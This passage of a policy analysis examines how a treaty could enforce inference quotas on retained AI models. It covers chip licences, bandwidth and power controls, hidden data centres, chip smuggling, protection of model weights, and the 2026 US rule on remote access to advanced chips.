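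Total computing is the only one of the five that inspectors could limit today without trusting the operator, and they could limit it only for a whole site, with a ceiling in chip-hours. A treaty could apply the ceiling to a retained model by assigning it particular chips and having inspectors re-run samples of the work done on the other chips to check that the model wasn't running there. This would require sealed audits and tamper-resistant records, which researchers are still designing. Until those exist, a quota for one model would rely on the company's own logs, and nobody has measured how inaccurate such logs are when a company is under pressure to cheat.

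## Enforcing a quota, and where it fails

An inspector who reads a company's logs learns of a breach only after the extra computing is done. Several proposals would build the limit into the hardware, so that chips slow down or stop when an operator reaches its quota. These controls could work well in buildings that inspectors know about, but they do nothing about chips elsewhere, and a few servers are enough to run a very capable model.

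### Controls on the chips

A metered licence works like prepaid electricity. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number and stores the regulator's public key in it. The regulator writes a short message stating the chip's number and how much work it may do, and signs it with a private key. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and stops at zero until the operator loads a new licence. It also has to record which licences it has used, or the operator could load the same one twice.

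A licence for 5×10^20 FLOP would last one H100 about a month at 20 per cent of its peak speed. To enforce the earlier example quota of 10^25 FLOP a month, a regulator would issue 20,000 such licences each month. The chip counts operations regardless of which model it runs, so a quota on one retained model would still need its own set of chips.

No regulator uses such licences on AI chips today. In 2024, James Petrie published a design for them that needs only a firmware update. He estimated that existing chips could support it within a year if they can verify their firmware, block a return to older versions, and store data securely when switched off. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 can do all three. An owner with the right equipment could still defeat the design by tampering with the chip, but doing so reliably on thousands of chips would be difficult.

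Stronger protection needs new chips, which would reach existing data centres only as operators replaced their old chips. The MIRI draft would slow this replacement because it allows the United States and China to limit chip production. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. They want tamper-resistant controls developed because finer control would allow more use of the chips with fewer inspections.

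Licensing also depends on who holds the private key. If each country licensed its own chips, a government that wanted to cheat could issue itself as many licences as it liked. If every licence needed both an American and a Chinese signature, either country could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Longer licences would make that threat less immediate, but an operator caught cheating on the first day of a one-month licence could keep cheating until it expired.

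A limit on operation rate restricts how fast a chip works, for instance by lowering its clock speed. Manufacturers can already set such limits at the factory. But an operator can make up for slower chips by adding more of them, so this control also needs a limit on the number of chips.

Aguirre also proposes that each chip store a list of the chips it may exchange data with and refuse all others, which would keep an operator from joining many small groups of chips into one large machine. This would seriously obstruct training, but it would do much less against a team of agents, because agents exchange text, which can travel through the ordinary computers that control the AI chips.

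Limits on bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries each second, have the same weakness, since text takes up so little of it. Nvidia has sold a chip with reduced bandwidth before, the A800, which it made for China in 2022 by cutting the A100's chip-to-chip connection from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A much stricter limit on how fast data can leave a building would help in another way, by protecting a model's weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost four months to copy a terabyte, which is the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter.

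Cutting the power is the most reliable control. Article VII of the MIRI draft calls for this wherever inspectors can't establish what chips are doing, and inspectors must then keep checking that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point. This shutdown requires no new technology, but it stops the hospital's work along with everything else.

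| Control | What it would take | Weakness as a limit on inference |
|---|---|---|
| Metered licence | A firmware update, perhaps within a year; new chips to resist tampering | Doesn't distinguish between models |
| Limit on operation rate | A factory setting or firmware | The operator can add chips |
| List of permitted connections | Probably new hardware to make it secure | Agents can share text by other routes |
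| Bandwidth limit | Existing network equipment, with inspection | Text needs very little bandwidth |
| Cutting power | Nothing new | Stops permitted work too |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which five include limits on bandwidth or delay, four include kill switches, three include licences that work without an internet connection, and two include limits on operation rate. They expect a combination of inspectors, cameras, measurements and, if necessary, complete shutdown to prevent violations inside monitored facilities. This is a judgement about technical feasibility, and they did not examine whether governments and companies would accept the cost or the intrusion.

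### What sixteen chips can do

The MIRI draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which a small company could afford. Under the earlier assumptions, these chips would run 320 instances of a model with 100 billion active parameters and generate a total of 16,000 tokens a second.

Memory is a separate constraint. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 have 1,280. A model with a trillion parameters in total takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which leaves 280 for the intermediate results the model stores as it processes text. If each token takes 70 kilobytes, which the most compact designs achieve, an agent working with 100,000 tokens needs 7 gigabytes, so only 40 such agents would fit. Storing the weights at 4 bits each would make room for about 110 but would reduce quality somewhat.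 So 320 is a reasonable estimate for short conversations but too high for agents that work with this much text.

The same chips are nearly useless for breaking the training cap. They would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's cap, at their full theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and six and a half years at a more realistic 30 per cent of that speed. The result would be one model, far below the best models the treaty leaves in service.

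Inference is also easier to split across sites than training, because separate instances don't need fast connections between them. An operator who wants 32,000 instances can run 320 at each of 100 sites, and if the police close one site, the other 99 can keep running. Research on training over slow connections is narrowing this difference, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, but has not removed it.

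A hidden training run is worth little until it is nearly finished, so inspectors who find it halfway through can prevent most of the harm. Hidden inference is harder to stop in time because it produces something useful within minutes. If a group of agents has already found a way into a bank's computers, seizing the chips they run on does not undo the discovery.

On the other hand, 320 instances are not many. They would need 94 days to write as much text as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team wrote in 88 hours. They would do the work of about ten people if a week of human work takes a billion tokens, the low end of AISI's estimate. An unmonitored cluster this size matters if the danger is a small team searching for software flaws, since 45 agents were enough for that, but very little if the aim is to slow the spread of AI through the economy.

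A treaty could lower the threshold from 16 chips to one, but inspectors would then have to find and visit far more sites. It could also ban one owner from having several unmonitored clusters. That would stop a company that buys chips openly, but not a group willing to use false names.

### Hidden capacity

Some operators will not declare their larger facilities either. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, keeping new chips from going unmonitored, and finding the chips that are already hidden. They conclude that as the forbidden activity needs fewer chips, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible.

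Analysts identify large data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and most buildings that small don't have such equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on supermarkets and hospitals. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

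Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10-megawatt figure from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. It found every facility above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample. The analysis also used only public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. It assumed that nobody was hiding the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone is, inspectors can't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

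Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load of that size. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to run 100 H100-equivalents. Millions of medium-sized commercial customers use a similar amount of electricity.

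Sales records account for more chips than satellite images do. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips could run 20 million instances if each chip were equal to an H100.

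This affects a quota more than a training cap, as the table shows. It lists how long a hidden site would take to train a model at MIRI's cap, or one the size of Grok 4, with its chips running at 30 per cent of peak. The last column uses the earlier estimate of 20 instances per chip.

| H100s at the site | Outward signs | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5×10^26 FLOP | Instances at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
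| 100,000 | 100 megawatts, hard to conceal | 9 hours | 6 months | 2 million |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers | 4 days | 5 years | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a supermarket's | 39 days | 53 years | 20,000 |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 13 months | more than 500 years | 2,000 |
| 16 | Two servers | 6.6 years | more than 3,000 years | 320 |

Small hidden sites are a problem for a training cap as well as an inference quota, since an operator with 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's cap in a little over a month. But unless the operator had found better training methods, its model would be much weaker than the best retained ones. Without such methods, matching Grok 4 within a year would require a site large enough that satellites would probably find it. If the operator had the weights of an existing model, however, it could run 20,000 copies on the same 1,000 chips on the first day.

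If inspectors can track new chips, the hidden stock should shrink over time as old chips wear out and aren't replaced. Only a few companies can make the most advanced processors, memory and manufacturing equipment, so Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, or stop production if tracking failed. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, which can run smaller models and which nobody proposes to track this way.

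Current export controls show how hard it is to track chips in practice. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese firms. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

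Even if all the missing chips were in a warehouse, the manufacturer had lost track of 50,000 of them, more than a third of one customer's purchases. If they had been H100s, they could have run a million model instances.

Estimates of total smuggling are larger. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, enough power for about 1.5 million H100s. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chip supply. Part of their public evidence is that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there. China counts goods by where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia still counts as an import from Taiwan. The category includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues argue that prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit mean many of the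 servers contain AI chips.

These smuggling cases are imperfect evidence about a treaty, because the United States was trying to track chips into a country that wanted them. Under the MIRI draft, China would be helping to find chips on its own territory. The smuggled chips would be a serious problem mainly if China chose not to declare them, or if some owners hid them from Beijing as well.

### Who holds the weights

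Hidden chips are useful only to someone who has a model to run on them, so how far a quota can be enforced depends on who has the weights.

A quota is most likely to work when a single company holds the model's weights. The company can keep the weights in a few buildings, encrypt them so that only listed chips can load them, and give inspectors a record of every copy. Customers send requests and receive answers without having the model. A regulator can then enforce the quota by licensing those chips, and a secret cluster elsewhere is harmless until someone copies the weights to it. The main dangers are that the company cheats or that a cloud provider serving the model keeps a copy. Limiting the number of sites would reduce both dangers and leave fewer places for a thief to attack.

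When the weights are public, a quota can cover only monitored data centres, and a company could avoid it by buying 16 chips and running the model privately. Assuming the chips last four years and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the cluster would cost about $140,000 a year, or less than 30 cents per million tokens if always busy. A strict quota on data centres would therefore push customers towards small private clusters, where nobody would be watching for misuse.

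Some open-weight models above MIRI's cap also need less compute to run than assumed in the earlier examples. By the same formula, 16 H100s would run about 860 instances of DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion active parameters, or about 6,300 of gpt-oss-120b. The memory needed for long texts would reduce both numbers.

Stolen weights fall between these two cases. A thief can copy the model as freely as if it were public, but other people can't, and using it openly would reveal the theft. The thief needs unmonitored chips or a data centre operator willing to lie about what is running, and re-running a sample of the data centre's answers could expose the lie. Criminals might be limited to small clusters. A government that stole a model could run 200,000 instances on 10,000 chips in a hidden facility, and no quota on the original owner would limit that.

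Ord argues that inference scaling makes having a model's weights less important. If a model needs a lot of compute to perform at its best, someone who downloads or steals it benefits little without a data centre. On this view, most of a quota's effect comes from the limit on unmonitored chips.

The argument is strongest for harms that need many copies of a model. A thief with 16 chips can't defraud millions of people on the scale a cloud company could. The argument is weaker for a single hard problem, because the same chips can process a billion tokens in less than a day. It would be stronger if the best future models needed far more than a billion tokens for each task. If one instance required 100 times the computing assumed in the earlier examples, 16 H100s could run only three instances, at least until engineers reduced the computing the model needs.

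Protecting a model's weights therefore does more than a quota can, and it has to happen before any theft or release. American law has recently moved away from such protection. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for model weights, as part of a wider rule that the government never enforced, and a new rule removed the classification in November 2026.

### The American rule on remote access

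That November rule is the closest working precedent for controlling how people use chips at a distance. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued it. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the bureau had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that those controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. So a Chinese company that could not legally import a chip could generally rent the same chip in Malaysia. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing.

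The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau decides each application individually. The rule covers both training and running models, so nobody has to tell the two apart to apply it.

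A data centre reaches the threshold when it gives these customers access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Multiplying by the number of bits makes scores comparable across number formats, because halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the score unchanged. A B200 therefore counts as a little more than two H100s whichever format the parties choose.

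Several terms deal with evasions that a deployment quota would also face. Data centres that share work and data as a unified whole count as one, even if they are far apart, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a connected system among several buildings. A data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers needs a licence if it later serves restricted ones above the threshold. Centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

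The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

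The threshold is high for a limit on inference. By the earlier assumptions, 750 H100s could run 15,000 instances, more than the team that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The same chips could reach MIRI's training cap in about 51 days. A company could also rent slightly less than the threshold in each of several unconnected data centres and run agents in all of them. A site of this size would use less than a megawatt, so satellites would be unlikely to find an undeclared one. The United States would have to rely on suppliers to check their customers.

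There are also larger gaps. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, so officials may have to check what a customer's chips are doing, which is the hardest thing to verify. The Bureau of Industry and Security has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they can't download it. Wiley's lawyers think the new rule narrows that position without overturning it.

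It is too early to know whether the rule works. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Those reactions may owe as much to the Megaspeed scandal as to the rule. Even so, they suggest that a government with power over suppliers can quickly change what happens in other countries, before it has inspected any buildings.

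The United States also has a small precedent for a numerical quota. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an applicant must show that the total TPP it exports will be at most half of what it ships to US customers for domestic use. The applicant must also list any remote users it expects in China and certain other countries. This ceiling is easy to check because it applies to chip sales, but it does not limit how much anyone uses the chips afterwards.

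A treaty could adapt the November rule by making the licence depend on the model instead of the customer's nationality. A data centre would need permission before giving anyone more than a set amount of computing to run a retained model, with the same provisions for linked sites and later changes of use. This would be harder to enforce, because a supplier can look up where a company is headquartered but can't see which weights a customer has loaded onto rented chips unless the customer lets someone check.
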